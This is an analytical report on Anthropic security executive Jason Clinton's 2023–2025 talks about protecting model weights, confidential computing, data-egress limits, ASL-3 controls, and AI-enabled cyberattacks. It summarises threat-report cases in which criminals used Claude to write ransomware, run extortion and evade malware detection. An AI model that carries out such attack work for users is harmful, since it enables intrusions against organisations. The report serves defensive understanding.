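# Jason Clinton's conference talks and podcast interviews on AI security, 2023–2025

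## Jason Clinton's role and the record of the appearances

Jason Clinton is a security executive at Anthropic, which develops the Claude AI models. He joined in April 2023 as its first chief information security officer (CISO), the executive responsible for protecting an organisation's systems and data, and later became deputy CISO. From December 2023 to September 2025 he spoke at conferences, on podcasts and to reporters about how to stop people from stealing AI models, what attackers and defenders can do with them, and how companies should manage AI systems that work much as employees do. He attached dates to several of his forecasts, so readers can check them.

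### Career and titles

Clinton came from Google, where he had spent 11 years, according to VentureBeat's December 2023 interview *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights*. In his last job there, he led infrastructure security for the Chrome browser. Databricks' speaker biography, *Jason Clinton*, describes the work as defence against "advanced persistent threats", which are well-funded attackers, often states, who get into a network and stay there. Black Hat's *Jason Clinton* (2024) adds earlier work on the security of Android Pay and on build integrity for ChromeOS, which means ensuring that the software Google ships is what its engineers wrote. Clinton told VentureBeat that "there are no AI security experts", and his own background was in conventional security.

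At the end of 2023 Anthropic had roughly 300 employees, and Clinton was one of three senior leaders who reported to the chief executive, Dario Amodei. He was responsible for physical security, compliance and internal IT as well as detecting attacks. In *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, Jeffrey (2024), who had left Anthropic in 2022, recalled a time when two people there worked on security part-time. Jeffrey put the security team in February 2024 at a few dozen people under Clinton, with plans to double.

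Clinton's title most likely changed from CISO to deputy CISO between September and December 2025. In *Securing the AI-Powered Future*, a talk in Las Vegas, Clinton (2025) told the audience "I'm the CISO at Anthropic". He also mentioned examples of criminal use of AI that Anthropic had published three or four weeks before. That fits Anthropic (2025), a threat report from August, and puts the talk in September. The Stack later reported that Anthropic had hired Vitaly Gudanets, formerly head of security at Netflix, as CISO, and that Clinton was staying on as deputy. Hill gave the same account in *Anthropic Expands Security Team With CISO Hire From Netflix*. The Stack placed the hire in the same year that the researcher Elad Beber found bugs in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and his findings date from 2025. The change had happened by 12 May 2026, when Anthropic's *Secure the Advantage*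 (2026) presented Clinton as deputy CISO. CyberCon's *Anthropic CISO session with Jason Clinton* (2026) gave him the same title for a talk that October.

### Terms

Much of what Clinton had to protect sits in one file, which holds Claude's model weights. A large language model (LLM), the kind of system behind Claude, is a network of simple units, and the weights are the numbers, set during training, that determine the strength of the connections between them. VentureBeat described Claude's weights as a terabyte-sized file. Anyone who copies the file can run the model without paying for the training, and the company that built it cannot monitor how they use it. Customers of a company like Anthropic send text to its servers and get text back, without ever holding the file. Some other developers publish their weights.

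Anthropic published *Frontier Model Security* (2023) three months after Clinton joined. It called the security of frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time, "a critical priority", and it recommended practices that Anthropic was itself still putting in place.

Anthropic manages these risks under its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), which requires stricter safety and security measures as models become more capable. The measures are grouped into numbered AI Safety Levels. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes the third level, ASL-3, as two standards. The deployment standard aims to make a model harder to use for catastrophic harm, and the security standard aims to make its weights harder to steal. Anthropic first activated ASL-3 in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. The previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, had not required those protections,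 but the company had begun preparing because it expected that upcoming models might. Clinton's job included upholding the security part of the RSP.

An insider threat is the risk that someone with legitimate access misuses it, or that an attacker takes over that access. Even strong defenses against outsiders do little to stop someone who already has access, so companies add internal controls, such as requiring a second engineer to approve every code change.

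An AI agent is an AI model that uses tools and takes a series of actions towards a goal. If someone asks about an unpaid invoice, a chatbot writes an answer, whereas an agent could open the accounting system, find the invoice and pay it. To do that, the agent needs accounts and permissions, and by 2025 Clinton was arguing that companies should therefore think about agents much as they think about insiders.

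Scaling laws are measured patterns in how models improve as computing power, data and model size grow. In the simplest version, a model's prediction error follows L = a·C^(−b), where C is the computation used in training and a and b are constants that researchers fit to experiments. Each tenfold increase in computation cuts the error by about the same proportion. Progress is therefore predictable but expensive, because each step takes ten times as much computation as the last.

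Clinton relied on this idea more than any other. In Las Vegas he said that the computation used to build models had grown about fourfold a year since the perceptron, a neural network from 1957. That rate can't be right for the whole period. Fourfold annual growth over 70 years would multiply computation by about 10^42, but the largest training runs of 2025 used roughly 10^26 or 10^27 operations, so the perceptron would have been trained with a tiny fraction of one operation. The rate does roughly fit the years since 2010, and Clinton's forecasts depend only on the recent trend. A more important problem is that four times the computation does not make a model four times as capable. Sierra Ventures' *Inside Enterprise AI Security* quotes Clinton promising executives a "4× more powerful model" by the time their current projects finish, which blurs the difference between computation and capability.

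### The appearances

The Las Vegas talk is the only one of these appearances with a complete published text. IT Revolution, which ran the summit, published a transcript of about 21 minutes. The host, Gene Kim, says in the introduction that Clinton also spent a day at the company's forum that April, where about 60 guests met for three days to write guidance papers.

Press interviews are the next best source, since they quote him directly, though a reporter chose the quotes. The VentureBeat article is the longest. At the Black Hat security conference in August 2024, he spoke to Infosecurity Magazine about the Coalition for Secure AI, a new industry group, for *CoSAI, Combating AI Risks Through Industry Collaboration*. A few days later he spoke at DEF CON, the large hacker conference in the same city, and *World's biggest hacker fest spotlights AI's soaring importance* (Goldman, 2024) quotes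 some of his remarks. He first told the news site Axios that "virtual employees", AI agents with their own memory, role and passwords, were about a year away. Fortune's *AI employees with 'memories' and company passwords are a year away* (Nolan, 2025) then reported the prediction.

Clinton appeared alongside competitors more than once. *Securing the Black Box* (de la Garza, Knight and colleagues, 2024), a podcast from the investment firm a16z, brought together the security chiefs of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Later that year, Techstrong TV's *Generative AI and Security* (2024) paired Clinton with Joshua Saxe of Meta for an online session. *Shaping the Future of AI Security Through Collaboration* (Jaffer, Clinton and colleagues, 2025) was a panel at the RSA Conference (RSAC), a yearly security trade show. In *Protecting Our Future from AI With Jason Clinton (Anthropic)* (2024),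 he was also the season-finale guest on AI Confidential, a podcast about confidential computing, which means running software in hardware-isolated memory that the machine's operator cannot read.

Some written records of the appearances are poor. *Securing AI at the Frontier*, a machine-generated summary of Clinton's 2024 talk at a workshop of the Foresight Institute, a technology non-profit, misstates his title as "Chief Executive Security Officer", so the rest of it may also contain errors.

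In 2025 he appears to have given the same talk several times. He presented *An Update from the LLM Scaling Laws Frontier* (Clinton, 2025) at a Cloud Security Alliance summit in April, promising to survey what the latest growth in computation had brought to security and what 2026 would add. The same title, with slight variations, appears in Confidential Computing Summit's *The Summit for Confidential Data and AI* (2025) for June and in Techstrong TV's *An Update From the LLM Scaling Laws Frontier* (2025) for July. In August he gave the talk at DEF CON, on the stage of the AI Cyber Challenge, a contest in which teams build AI systems that find and repair software bugs. The stage programme, AIxCC (2025), gives only the title, and DARPA, the US defence research agency behind the contest, named him among those taking part. The abstracts are too similar to show whether he revised the talk between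 appearances.

Another talk that August may have been the most informative of all, but only a one-line abstract remains. Clinton had a 20-minute slot at the AI Security Forum (2025) to tell about 200 researchers, engineers and policymakers how Anthropic reached ASL-3 and what was hard about it.

| Date | Venue | Format | Surviving record | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | VentureBeat | Press interview | Article with quotations | VentureBeat |
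| May 2024 | a16z podcast | Discussion with OpenAI and Google DeepMind | Recording, description | de la Garza and colleagues |
| May 2024 | Foresight Institute workshop | Talk | Video, machine-made summary | *Securing AI at the Frontier* |
| July 2024 | RSAC Virtual | Q&A with Joshua Saxe | Video, abstract | Techstrong TV |
| August 2024 | Black Hat USA | Press interview | Article with quotations | Infosecurity Magazine |
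| August 2024 | DEF CON | Talk and press interview | Short quotations | Goldman |
| 2024 | Sierra Ventures CXO Summit | Conversation with Mark Fernandes | Host's summary, one quotation | Sierra Ventures |
| December 2024 | AI Confidential podcast | Interview | Recording, description | AI Confidential |
| April 2025 | Axios | Press interview | Article, later press reports | Nolan |
| April 2025 | IT Revolution Forum | One-day visit | Mention by the host | Clinton |
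| April 2025 | Cloud Security Alliance Summit at RSAC | Talk | Abstract | Clinton |
| April 2025 | RSA Conference | Panel with OpenAI and Google | Video, machine-made summary | Jaffer and colleagues |
| June 2025 | Confidential Computing Summit | Keynote | Abstract; separate podcast interview | Confidential Computing Summit |
| July 2025 | RSAC Virtual | Talk | Video, abstract | Techstrong TV |
| August 2025 | AI Security Forum, Las Vegas | 20-minute talk | One-line abstract | AI Security Forum |
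| August 2025 | DEF CON, AI Cyber Challenge stage | Talk | Title | AIxCC |
| September 2025 | IT Revolution summit, Las Vegas | Talk | Full transcript, video | Clinton |

### Limits of the record

Clinton spoke in all of these settings as an officer of a company that sells AI. After Anthropic announced that it had disrupted a hacking campaign run largely through Claude Code, Jones (2025) complained in *Spotting cybercrime is working for Anthropic's marketing* that in AI marketing generally, "the more apocalyptic the better". A warning that models will soon carry out sophisticated attacks also advertises their capabilities. Reassurance can also serve the company. The RSA panel concluded that defenders currently had the advantage, and the machine-written review attached to the panel's summary described "an obvious conflict of interest" in hearing that from the companies building the models.

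This matters more for some statements than for others. If Clinton predicts that something will happen within a year, anyone can check a year later, whatever his motive was. For statements about the inside of Anthropic, such as the share of its code that Claude writes, readers have to take the company's word. A security chief also has good reason to leave out details that would help an attacker, so if he doesn't mention a particular defence, that is weak evidence that it doesn't exist.

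The hosts mostly had little reason to press Clinton. Aaron Fulkerson, who interviewed him for AI Confidential, runs Opaque, a company that sells confidential computing and organised the June 2025 summit. Two other hosts, Sierra Ventures and a16z, are investment firms. VentureBeat is the clearest exception, because its article reported Clinton's concerns alongside those of open-source developers who thought locking up weights was futile or even harmful.

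There is very little record of what audiences asked. Techstrong TV advertised the 2024 session with Saxe as a "quickly paced Q&A", but the session's written abstract lists none of the questions. The Las Vegas transcript ends with Clinton's thanks and contains no audience questions. Clinton did ask the audience who knew the phrase "AGI-pilled", which he defined as the view that models will get smarter. By his count, four or five people raised a hand.

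## Protecting model weights: the 2023 VentureBeat interview and later talks

In December 2023 Clinton told VentureBeat that he spent almost half his time thinking about how to protect "that one file", which held Claude's weights. The file got more of Anthropic's attention and security resources than any other asset. He worried about opportunistic criminals, terrorist groups and well-funded state hackers.

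### The motive

Clinton said Anthropic cared much more about non-proliferation, or keeping a powerful technology away from people who would misuse it, than about guarding valuable intellectual property. He knew that some people assumed otherwise. Outsiders can't easily test his claim, since both motives call for the same security measures. But a company protecting a trade secret should worry most about competitors, while one trying to prevent misuse should worry most about terrorists and hostile states. This difference came up again in a 2025 dispute over Anthropic's cloud providers.

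VentureBeat presented the interview alongside an interim report from RAND, a policy research non-profit. RAND researchers had counted 40 ways to steal weights, including break-ins, stolen passwords and tampering with suppliers' software, and found evidence that attackers were already using them. Sella Nevo, one of the researchers, was not worried about the models of 2023, but he thought it plausible that within two years models would matter for national security, for example by helping someone develop a biological weapon. He warned that companies were "not on track" to protect them by then.

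Other institutions were also paying more attention to protecting model weights. A White House executive order required developers to tell the federal government who held the weights of powerful dual-use models and how those weights were protected. OpenAI said it shared the weights of its unreleased models only with Microsoft.

Clinton's remark that there were no AI security experts was partly about hiring. He looked for strong security engineers who could learn quickly, because new chips and computing clusters arrived so often that what they knew could be wrong within a month. His team also had to avoid slowing researchers who wanted to get their work out. He expected attackers to find vulnerabilities more easily, and predicted that companies would soon have to patch their software every day.

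### The case for open weights

VentureBeat also quoted people who disagreed. Rishi Bommasani and Percy Liang of Stanford, with Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan of Princeton, had argued in a policy brief that the important question was marginal risk. On this view, one has to show that someone could do more harm with an open model than with a closed model or older technology such as a search engine. They found the evidence for such extra risk "quite limited", and they saw benefits in open weights, which make models easier to scrutinise and keep a few companies from dominating the market.

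Nicolas Patry, an engineer at Hugging Face, which hosts open models, argued that security usually comes from openness because anyone can look for flaws. He compared secrecy to "security by obscurity", the widely criticised practice of relying on attackers not to know how a system works. The comparison seems only partly right, because cryptographers publish their designs but keep their keys secret, and a file of weights is in some ways more like a key than a design. Heather Frase of Georgetown University pointed out that a flaw in open-source software usually puts the people who installed it most at risk, so they have a reason to fix it. With open weights, the likely victims are other people, such as the targets of a deepfake scam.

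William Falcon, chief executive of Lightning AI, thought the whole effort came "too late" because people already knew how to train models and the open-source community was catching up quickly. He also thought open models helped researchers build better defensive tools. If he was right that the open-source community was catching up, protecting the weights can only delay others from getting comparable models. A company a year ahead of the best open model gains a year by preventing theft. Whether that is worth half of a security chief's time depends on how dangerous the newest models are and how defenders use the extra year.

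Clinton conceded part of this, agreeing that the open models of the day did "not pose the biggest risks", and concluded that governments should start by regulating frontier models. This fits the marginal-risk test, since a stolen model adds little danger if an equally good one is free to download. His case, like Nevo's, therefore depended on models that did not exist yet. He expected capabilities to keep growing, so open models would presumably reach the worrying level some years later, but he did not tell VentureBeat what governments should do then.

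### The defences Clinton described in 2024

At the Foresight Institute's workshop in May 2024, Clinton spoke about defending a frontier model against theft by states. The institute lists him among the presenters, but its written report, *2024 AGI* (2024), summarises 18 other keynotes and not his. The main remaining source is a machine-generated summary, and only its broad points deserve much trust.

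According to that summary, Clinton considered Anthropic a target for state attackers and wanted to copy the practices that large technology companies had developed against them. Filters would check what users sent to a model, and its outputs would be monitored. He recommended confidential computing, such as Amazon's Nitro system, to protect against insiders, including those working for a state. Anthropic relied on cloud providers for inference, or running a trained model, because their security infrastructure was better than anything a smaller company could build.

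A small company probably gets better security by renting space from Amazon or Google, but it also puts its most valuable file on machines that another company's staff maintain. Confidential computing is supposed to let the company use those machines without having to trust the people who run them.

Clinton gave another talk that year, "Toward AI Security Level 4: Protecting Model Weights", at the Confidential Computing Summit. In its abstract he described ASL-4 systems as models that could become the main source of a national security risk in some area, such as cyberattacks or biological weapons. He said developers should defend those models against "motivated nation state attackers", but offered only "early thoughts" on how to do it, including confidential computing for both training and inference. So when he talked about state attackers in 2024, he was at least partly describing a standard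 that Anthropic had not finished defining.

### How confidential computing works

Ordinary encryption protects a file in storage and on its way across a network. To use the file, however, a computer has to decrypt it, and at that moment someone who controls the machine may be able to copy it from memory. Cryptographers have a method for calculating on encrypted data directly, called homomorphic encryption, but it is still too slow for large AI models. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) explains how hardware can protect the weights during the calculation instead. Put simply, the process goes like this:

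1. The model's owner encrypts the weights and gives the key to a key management service, with a rule about which program may have it.
2. A machine in the cloud starts a trusted execution environment, an area of memory that the hardware isolates from everything else. Even the machine's own operating system can't read it, and the usual debugging tools don't work inside it.
3. The hardware measures the software that is starting up, including the program that will run the model. Each measurement is a kind of fingerprint, which changes if anyone alters the code.
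4. The hardware signs these measurements with a secret key of its own. The signed document is called an attestation.
5. The key management service checks the signature and compares the measurements with the ones the owner approved. It releases the key only if they match.
6. The program decrypts the weights inside the isolated area and answers users' requests. An administrator who copies the memory from outside gets only encrypted data.

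*Security for AI with Confidential Computing* (Bursell, 2025) puts the most emphasis on attestation. Without it, the owner would have to take the provider's word that the right program was running in the right kind of memory.

Most of an AI model's computation happens on accelerators such as GPUs, which are separate from the main processor, so the protected area has to extend to them. Some accelerators, including NVIDIA's H100, can decrypt data in their own private memory and produce attestations. For chips without these features, engineers have to attach the accelerator to the protected area on the main processor. Support was still uneven when Anthropic added Microsoft as its third major cloud provider in November 2025. Jang, in *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads*, noted that Google's own AI chips did not yet offer this support, and Anthropic was running models on those as well as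 on Amazon's and NVIDIA's. Jang concluded that weights are only as safe as the least secure chip or data centre that holds them.

The owner must also trust the provider to keep the hardware's signing key secret, because a thief with that key could forge attestations. The approved program must not leak the weights either. In RAND's final report, Nevo, Karpur and colleagues set out five security levels. Pattern Labs and Anthropic summarise the report as strongly recommending confidential computing for the top two, where the attackers include states. At those levels the hardware should also resist physical attacks, the encryption key should originate inside the protected area, and someone should audit and sign the code that runs there.

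Clinton returned to the subject in December 2024 as a guest on AI Confidential. The published description mentions data privacy, sovereignty and an "optimistic perspective" on confidential AI, but gives none of the arguments from the 43-minute conversation. In a June 2026 keynote abstract, Clinton (2026) argued that advanced models would soon let developers stop shipping security bugs, and that this advantage for defenders would reverse "overnight" if the weights leaked. He called confidential computing "the control that protects the control". He was now also describing the weights as something defenders would depend on, after describing them in 2023 mainly as dangerous in the wrong hands.

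### Limits on outbound traffic

Keri Warr, a security engineer at Anthropic, presented a much simpler defence at the Foresight workshop. Large models take up terabytes, and a thief who gets only a small part of the file has nothing useful. According to the Foresight Institute, Warr therefore proposed sending all of a computing cluster's network traffic through a proxy, an intermediary machine. Companies already use proxies to filter where data may go. Warr's version would also limit how much data can pass, at a level that researchers would hardly notice in their normal work.

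The arithmetic is easy. The time needed to copy a file is its size in bits divided by the speed of the connection:

t = 8S / r

S is the size in bytes and r is the speed in bits per second. One terabyte is 8 trillion bits. At 10 gigabits a second, a thief needs 800 seconds, or about 13 minutes, and might well finish before anyone has read the alert. At 1 megabit a second, the same theft takes 8 million seconds, or about 93 days, which gives defenders time to notice it, although the limit doesn't stop an attacker from getting in. These speeds are illustrations, not Anthropic's settings.

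A company that sells access to a model can't set the limit on outgoing data as low as it likes, because the model's answers have to get out. In February 2024 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that ChatGPT was producing about 100 billion words a day. At six bytes a word, that is 600 gigabytes a day, so an attacker who could disguise pieces of the weights as ordinary answers could move a terabyte in less than two days. Giving each data centre its own, lower limit reduces the problem but doesn't eliminate it.

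Anthropic did adopt upload limits, as Roy Rinberg confirmed in later research with Warr and others. In its May 2025 report on ASL-3, Anthropic called them "preliminary" and more experimental than its other controls. The company hoped to lower the limits over time until even a thief who had already broken into its systems would find it very hard to get the weights out unnoticed, but it had evidently not reached that point. Setting the limits had already brought one benefit, because engineers first had to work out what data was leaving the company's systems. Anthropic also thought it might eventually have to keep weights on networks with no outside connection.

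### What Anthropic had in place for ASL-3

Clinton's August 2025 talk at the AI Security Forum, "The Path to ASL-3 at Anthropic", was about this work, but its abstract doesn't list any of the challenges. For details, readers have to consult the ASL-3 report that Anthropic published three months before the talk.

Anthropic had added more than 100 security controls, including two-party control, which it had recommended to the whole industry in July 2023. An employee who needed access to the weights now had to use a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval, and the access expired automatically. A thief who took over one employee's account would still need to fool or recruit somebody else. Company laptops would run only approved software, and the most sensitive code needed extra reviews. In its plans of October 2024, Anthropic (2023) had also described setting out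 fake model weights as bait for intruders, and the ASL-3 report confirms that it was using decoys of some kind.

Under the policy, a company at this level was expected to need 5–10% of its employees in security. Anthropic had 5.2%, near the bottom of that range, even counting people in "security-adjacent roles". The company listed reducing the "exceptions and bypasses" to its own controls as remaining work, so some of the 100 controls evidently had gaps. Outside auditors had reviewed the initial design and suggested important improvements.

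The standard also covers fewer attackers than Clinton's remarks in 2023 might suggest. In version 2.2 of the Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic undertook to be "highly protected" against these groups:

- hacktivists, criminal hackers and terrorist organisations
- corporate espionage teams
- employees without access to systems that process the weights
- state programmes that use broad, untargeted techniques

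The security standard that Anthropic activated in 2025 left out states that target the company specifically, along with about ten other groups with comparable resources. Anthropic reasoned that a model at this level would not add much to what such attackers can already do. The exclusion is defensible, and it fits Clinton's 2024 plan to deal with determined state attackers at ASL-4. Still, the standard mostly did not cover the "highly-resourced nation-state operations" that VentureBeat listed among his concerns.

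Anthropic narrowed the scope further in May 2025, the same month it activated ASL-3. Until 14 May, the policy had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". Version 2.2 excluded all sophisticated insiders, whether or not a state was behind them, according to Anthropic's list of changes. A footnote defines sophisticated insiders as those who have lasting access to systems that process the weights, or who can request temporary access.

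### The dispute over cloud providers

In November 2025 a critic argued on an online forum that Anthropic was probably breaking this policy, which covered corporate espionage teams. Anthropic ran Claude in many Amazon and Google data centres and had just agreed to use Microsoft's too. If a senior executive at one of those companies ordered employees to steal the weights, they could get almost unlimited physical access to the machines and alter the access logs. The critic thought a competent team could then extract the weights without much trouble, and took the Pattern Labs and Anthropic paper as a sign that ordinary data centres did not yet have the necessary protections.

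The critic's complaint was that a published commitment should be accurate as worded. The critic thought such a theft was unlikely, putting the chance that any of the three companies would consider it worth trying in the next year at about 6%, and did not consider Anthropic reckless for using their data centres.

Clinton answered that Anthropic applied its ASL-3 protections everywhere it deployed its models, including in the cloud, and had made no exceptions. He could not discuss specific partners. The critic then asked whether this meant a provider could not extract the weights even with its executives' support. By the critic's account, Clinton replied very briefly that the May 2025 update had addressed this by excluding sophisticated insiders.

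This answer works only if a cloud provider's staff and executives count as Anthropic's insiders. The policy's wording makes that hard to accept, because Anthropic attached the footnote about insiders to the words "internal employees" and dealt with partners' data centres separately, under "third-party environments". But security specialists often use "insider" for anyone with authorised access, whoever employs them, and the footnote does define sophisticated insiders by their access to systems.

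Holden Karnofsky, who also works at Anthropic, at first agreed with Clinton that the policy did not cover this threat. He also doubted that the cloud companies had teams that stole from partners, or that their executives would approve such theft. He later explained that he had understood "sophisticated insiders" to mean people with authorised access to the weights, and was not sure why the policy mentioned access to systems instead. On his reading, Anthropic has promised to guard against a provider's employee who can reach the machines but has no permission to touch the weights. Karnofsky believed that Anthropic was keeping that promise, but said that this was not his decision and that he did not know every detail of how the company had vetted its partners.

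If Karnofsky's reading is right, the exclusion Clinton pointed to doesn't settle the matter, which depends on how good the providers' defences are. Some evidence favours Anthropic. It required partners to have controls equivalent to its own, such as access approval, audit logs and protection against insiders. Amazon designed Nitro so that none of its operators can access customers' data, and an outside firm has checked the design, as Pattern Labs and Anthropic note. But that check didn't cover Google's or Microsoft's machines, and attackers with physical access to hardware have a long record of defeating its protections. Since Clinton would not discuss individual partners, outsiders could not tell whether the defences were good enough.

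Karnofsky's explanation of his priorities also resembles what Clinton had told VentureBeat two years earlier. For models at this level, Karnofsky was mainly worried about individual terrorists and small groups, and he did not think theft by a large cloud company would add much to the danger. This reasoning is consistent with a goal of non-proliferation, but less so with a policy that lists corporate espionage teams among the attackers it covers. Karnofsky said he would push for clearer wording in the next version, which took effect in February 2026 as part of a complete rewrite of the policy.

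## Attackers and defenders: forecasts and panels from 2023 to 2025

Attackers and defenders can use the same AI model to search a program for flaws, so a lot depends on who finds a flaw first and how quickly the fix reaches vulnerable computers. Clinton often discussed this contest, and he sounded more hopeful about defenders at some times than at others.

### The daily patching forecast

Microsoft releases most of its security fixes on the second Tuesday of each month, which administrators call Patch Tuesday. In December 2023, Clinton told VentureBeat that in "a year, maybe two years" everybody would be installing patches every day instead.

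His reason was that attackers would find vulnerabilities far more easily. Daily patching would shorten the wait for fixes, which matters because a flaw is dangerous from the moment an attacker learns of it until the user installs the fix. On a monthly schedule, a fix that is ready the day after Patch Tuesday waits about four weeks, and the average wait is about two. That was tolerable while attackers also needed weeks to turn a flaw into a working attack. If AI cuts their work to hours, they can use most of the wait to break in. Once a fix is released, attackers can also compare the old and new versions of the program, see what changed, and go after anyone who hasn't updated.

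The forecast had not come true when its two years ended in December 2025. Microsoft still released patches monthly, averaging about 100 fixes a month around that time, according to Krebs on Security's *Microsoft Fixes Nearly 1,100 Security Vulnerabilities* (2026). The surge came half a year later. Microsoft fixed at least 118 flaws in May 2026, more than 600 in July, more than 1,400 in October and 1,093 in November. The company credits AI with helping to find and fix so many. But users can install a monthly batch of a thousand fixes all at once, so the volume alone doesn't force anyone to patch daily.

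Other software makers did speed up. In May 2026 Krebs on Security (2026) named Apple, Google, Mozilla and Oracle among the companies that were fixing near-record numbers of bugs, patching more often, or both. Help Net Security's *Oracle rolls out monthly security patch updates* describes the small monthly release that Oracle added to its quarterly ones. Oracle also continuously updates the services it runs for customers, which is close to what Clinton had in mind. Customers who run Oracle's software themselves still have to install the patches.

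Even urgent fixes can take weeks to install. One of the November flaws, in Microsoft Outlook, was already under attack when Microsoft released the fix. A researcher had found the flaw using Claude, but the US cybersecurity agency CISA gave federal agencies about 20 days, until the end of the month, to install the fix, according to Greig (2026) in *Microsoft’s Patch Tuesday surpasses 1,000 bugs for second month in a row*.

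The harm to defenders from slow patching is less clear. KBY Technologies' *Patch Tuesday 2026* (2026), a small outlet's count from Microsoft's data, lists 5,552 flaws for the year by 30 November, 4.7 times the 2025 figure. Microsoft had marked only 21 of them as exploited, compared with 23 the year before. The exploited share fell from about 2% to 0.4%, which suggests that defenders found most of the extra flaws before attackers could use them. However, Microsoft can only mark a flaw as exploited if somebody has noticed an attack.

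By contrast, Verizon's 2026 breach report ranked exploited flaws as the top cause of breaches for the first time in 19 years, according to Bermingham in *Patch Tuesday Can’t Keep Pace with AI. Here’s How to Recalibrate*, a blog post from a company that sells patching software. Both findings could be right, since Verizon counts break-ins through any company's software, including old flaws that the victims had never patched. Clinton was right that AI would find flaws much faster, but he was wrong about the date, and so far most organisations have not responded as he expected.

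### The 2024 and 2025 panels

On the a16z podcast in May 2024, Clinton appeared with Matt Knight of OpenAI and Vijay Bolina of Google DeepMind. Joel de la Garza, a former security chief at Box and Citigroup, asked them how language models change offence and defence, and how states misuse them. The written description of the episode, by de la Garza and colleagues, lists these topics but doesn't attribute a view to any of the three guests, so it doesn't show whether Clinton still expected attackers to gain the most.

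Sierra Ventures' account of a conversation with him that year is fairly upbeat. According to it, security teams were already using AI to analyse warning signs faster and test their hypotheses earlier, and AI might catch defects before software reached production. The wording is the host's, though, and the only direct quotation is about how quickly models improve.

On 29 April 2025 Clinton and Knight appeared at the RSA Conference with Sandra Joyce, a vice president at Google Threat Intelligence. According to a machine-written summary of Jaffer and colleagues' panel, the speakers agreed that defenders were ahead but that their window was "closing fast". Nothing else in the written record confirms this. The conference abstract mentions cooperation between industry and government, and AI tools for "combatting bad actors", but not whether defenders were ahead. A review accompanying the summary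 also calls the panellists "three CISOs", but Joyce was not one. The summary is weak evidence of what the panel concluded, and even weaker evidence of what Clinton thought.

According to the review, Joyce brought data from monitoring criminal forums, and Clinton brought an Anthropic threat report, presumably the one from March 2025. Knight presented a curve showing capability doubling every ten months, or growing about 2.3-fold a year, but the review doesn't specify which capability.

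If the panel did take this view, it suited the speakers' employers. A company can more easily justify releasing a stronger model if defenders are ahead, and customers have a reason to buy AI security products soon if their lead is about to disappear. The summary's remedies included "sustained investment in AI-native security tooling". Google sells security products, and OpenAI and Anthropic sell models that can power them. Jamil Jaffer, the moderator, worked for an investment firm.

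### Cheap attacks

In his September 2025 talk in Las Vegas, Clinton said that the differences between kinds of attackers were "collapsing". AI let people who had never programmed write software, and some of them were criminals. He asked the audience to consider a novice who spends $100 on access to a model and carries out an attack as complex as the one on Colonial Pipeline, though he did not say that any novice had done this. If such an attack were possible, he argued, defenders would need automated protection for every part of their infrastructure that an attacker might reach. That would include using AI to attack their own software before release.

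An attack would have to cause major disruption to match the one on Colonial. In 2021 criminals infected the company with ransomware, which encrypts a victim's files and demands payment to unlock them, and the company shut down the largest fuel pipeline in the United States for several days. Getting in was fairly simple, because the attackers had a leaked password for an old remote-access account.

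Clinton supported the argument with cases that Anthropic had published a few weeks earlier. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) includes these four:

| Case | Attacker | What Claude did | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data extortion | A criminal | Scanned for weak systems, stole passwords, chose which data to take, wrote ransom notes | At least 17 organisations potentially affected; demands sometimes above $500,000 |
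| Remote worker fraud | North Korean operatives | Wrote applications, coached interviews, did much of the technical work | Jobs at large US companies, with the pay going to the regime |
| Ransomware for sale | A criminal in the UK | Wrote the encryption and the code that evades security software | Kits on sale for $400 to $1,200 |
| Intrusions in Vietnam | A Chinese group or individual | Built scanning tools and helped plan the attacks over nine months | Apparent break-ins at telecoms companies and government databases |

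Clinton mentioned the North Korean workers, which matches the report. But no case in the report fits his other example, a "state-associated actor" who had fully automated a ransomware attack. The extortionist automated much of the attack but was a criminal, and threatened to publish the data instead of encrypting it. The ransomware seller was also a criminal. The attacker in Vietnam did seem to work in China's interests, but was most likely collecting intelligence. Clinton had probably combined several cases.

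The mistake doesn't weaken his argument much, because the argument is about novices and the criminal cases are closer to that. The ransomware seller apparently could not have written working encryption without Claude. But the cheapest ransomware kit cost four times Clinton's $100, and buyers still had to break into a network. The extortionist did break into networks, but Anthropic (2025), in its shorter summary of the report, calls that person "sophisticated". So the report describes an unskilled person who made ransomware and a capable one who ran a campaign, but no unskilled person who did both.

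A year later the evidence was stronger. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers December 2025 to August 2026, concludes that "Sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers". Criminals whom Anthropic linked to the ShinyHunters group copied more than 2,100 sets of login tokens from over 40 companies' systems in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all the work. These tokens let a program into an account without a password. In another break-in, the attackers went from one stolen token to full control of a victim's cloud systems in roughly three hours. CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* reports that two Chinese undergraduates ran an operation that found more than a dozen possible zero-days, or flaws with no fix yet, in one month.

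The $100 hardly matters any more, because some attackers pay nothing. One ShinyHunters operator used a victim's stolen AI access key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. A lone activist also used stolen keys to target European political parties.

These are the most notable cases Anthropic found, and the company says they aren't typical. Many of the people involved had experience. There is good evidence that one skilled person can now do what used to take a team, but the evidence for Clinton's claim about complete beginners is weaker.

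The same report gives a further reason to automate defence. A Russian espionage operation used AI agents to check whether security products had detected its malware. If they had, the agents rewrote the malware until the products no longer detected it, and the operation used it again. A security team that writes each detection rule by hand would struggle to keep up.

### The forecasts of 2026

In December 2025 the investment firm Lightspeed released *How Anthropic Uses Claude for Security*, a podcast interview with Vitaly Gudanets, Clinton's successor as Anthropic's CISO. According to the episode description, Gudanets says that defenders are "losing ground" to attackers who use AI, and presents Claude as a way to reverse this.

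Two months later, Clinton himself gave a similar warning, telling a gathering of security executives that the next two years would be very bad for cybersecurity, according to Menlo Ventures' *Menlo’s 2026 AI Cyber Summit* (2026). Menlo invests in security companies, and its write-up ends with an invitation to founders building AI security products. It says that state hackers were still using AI mostly for mundane work such as phishing and simple scripts, so the warning was mainly about what would come next. If the machine-written summary of the RSA panel is right, Clinton had agreed that defenders were ahead less than ten months before he gave this warning.

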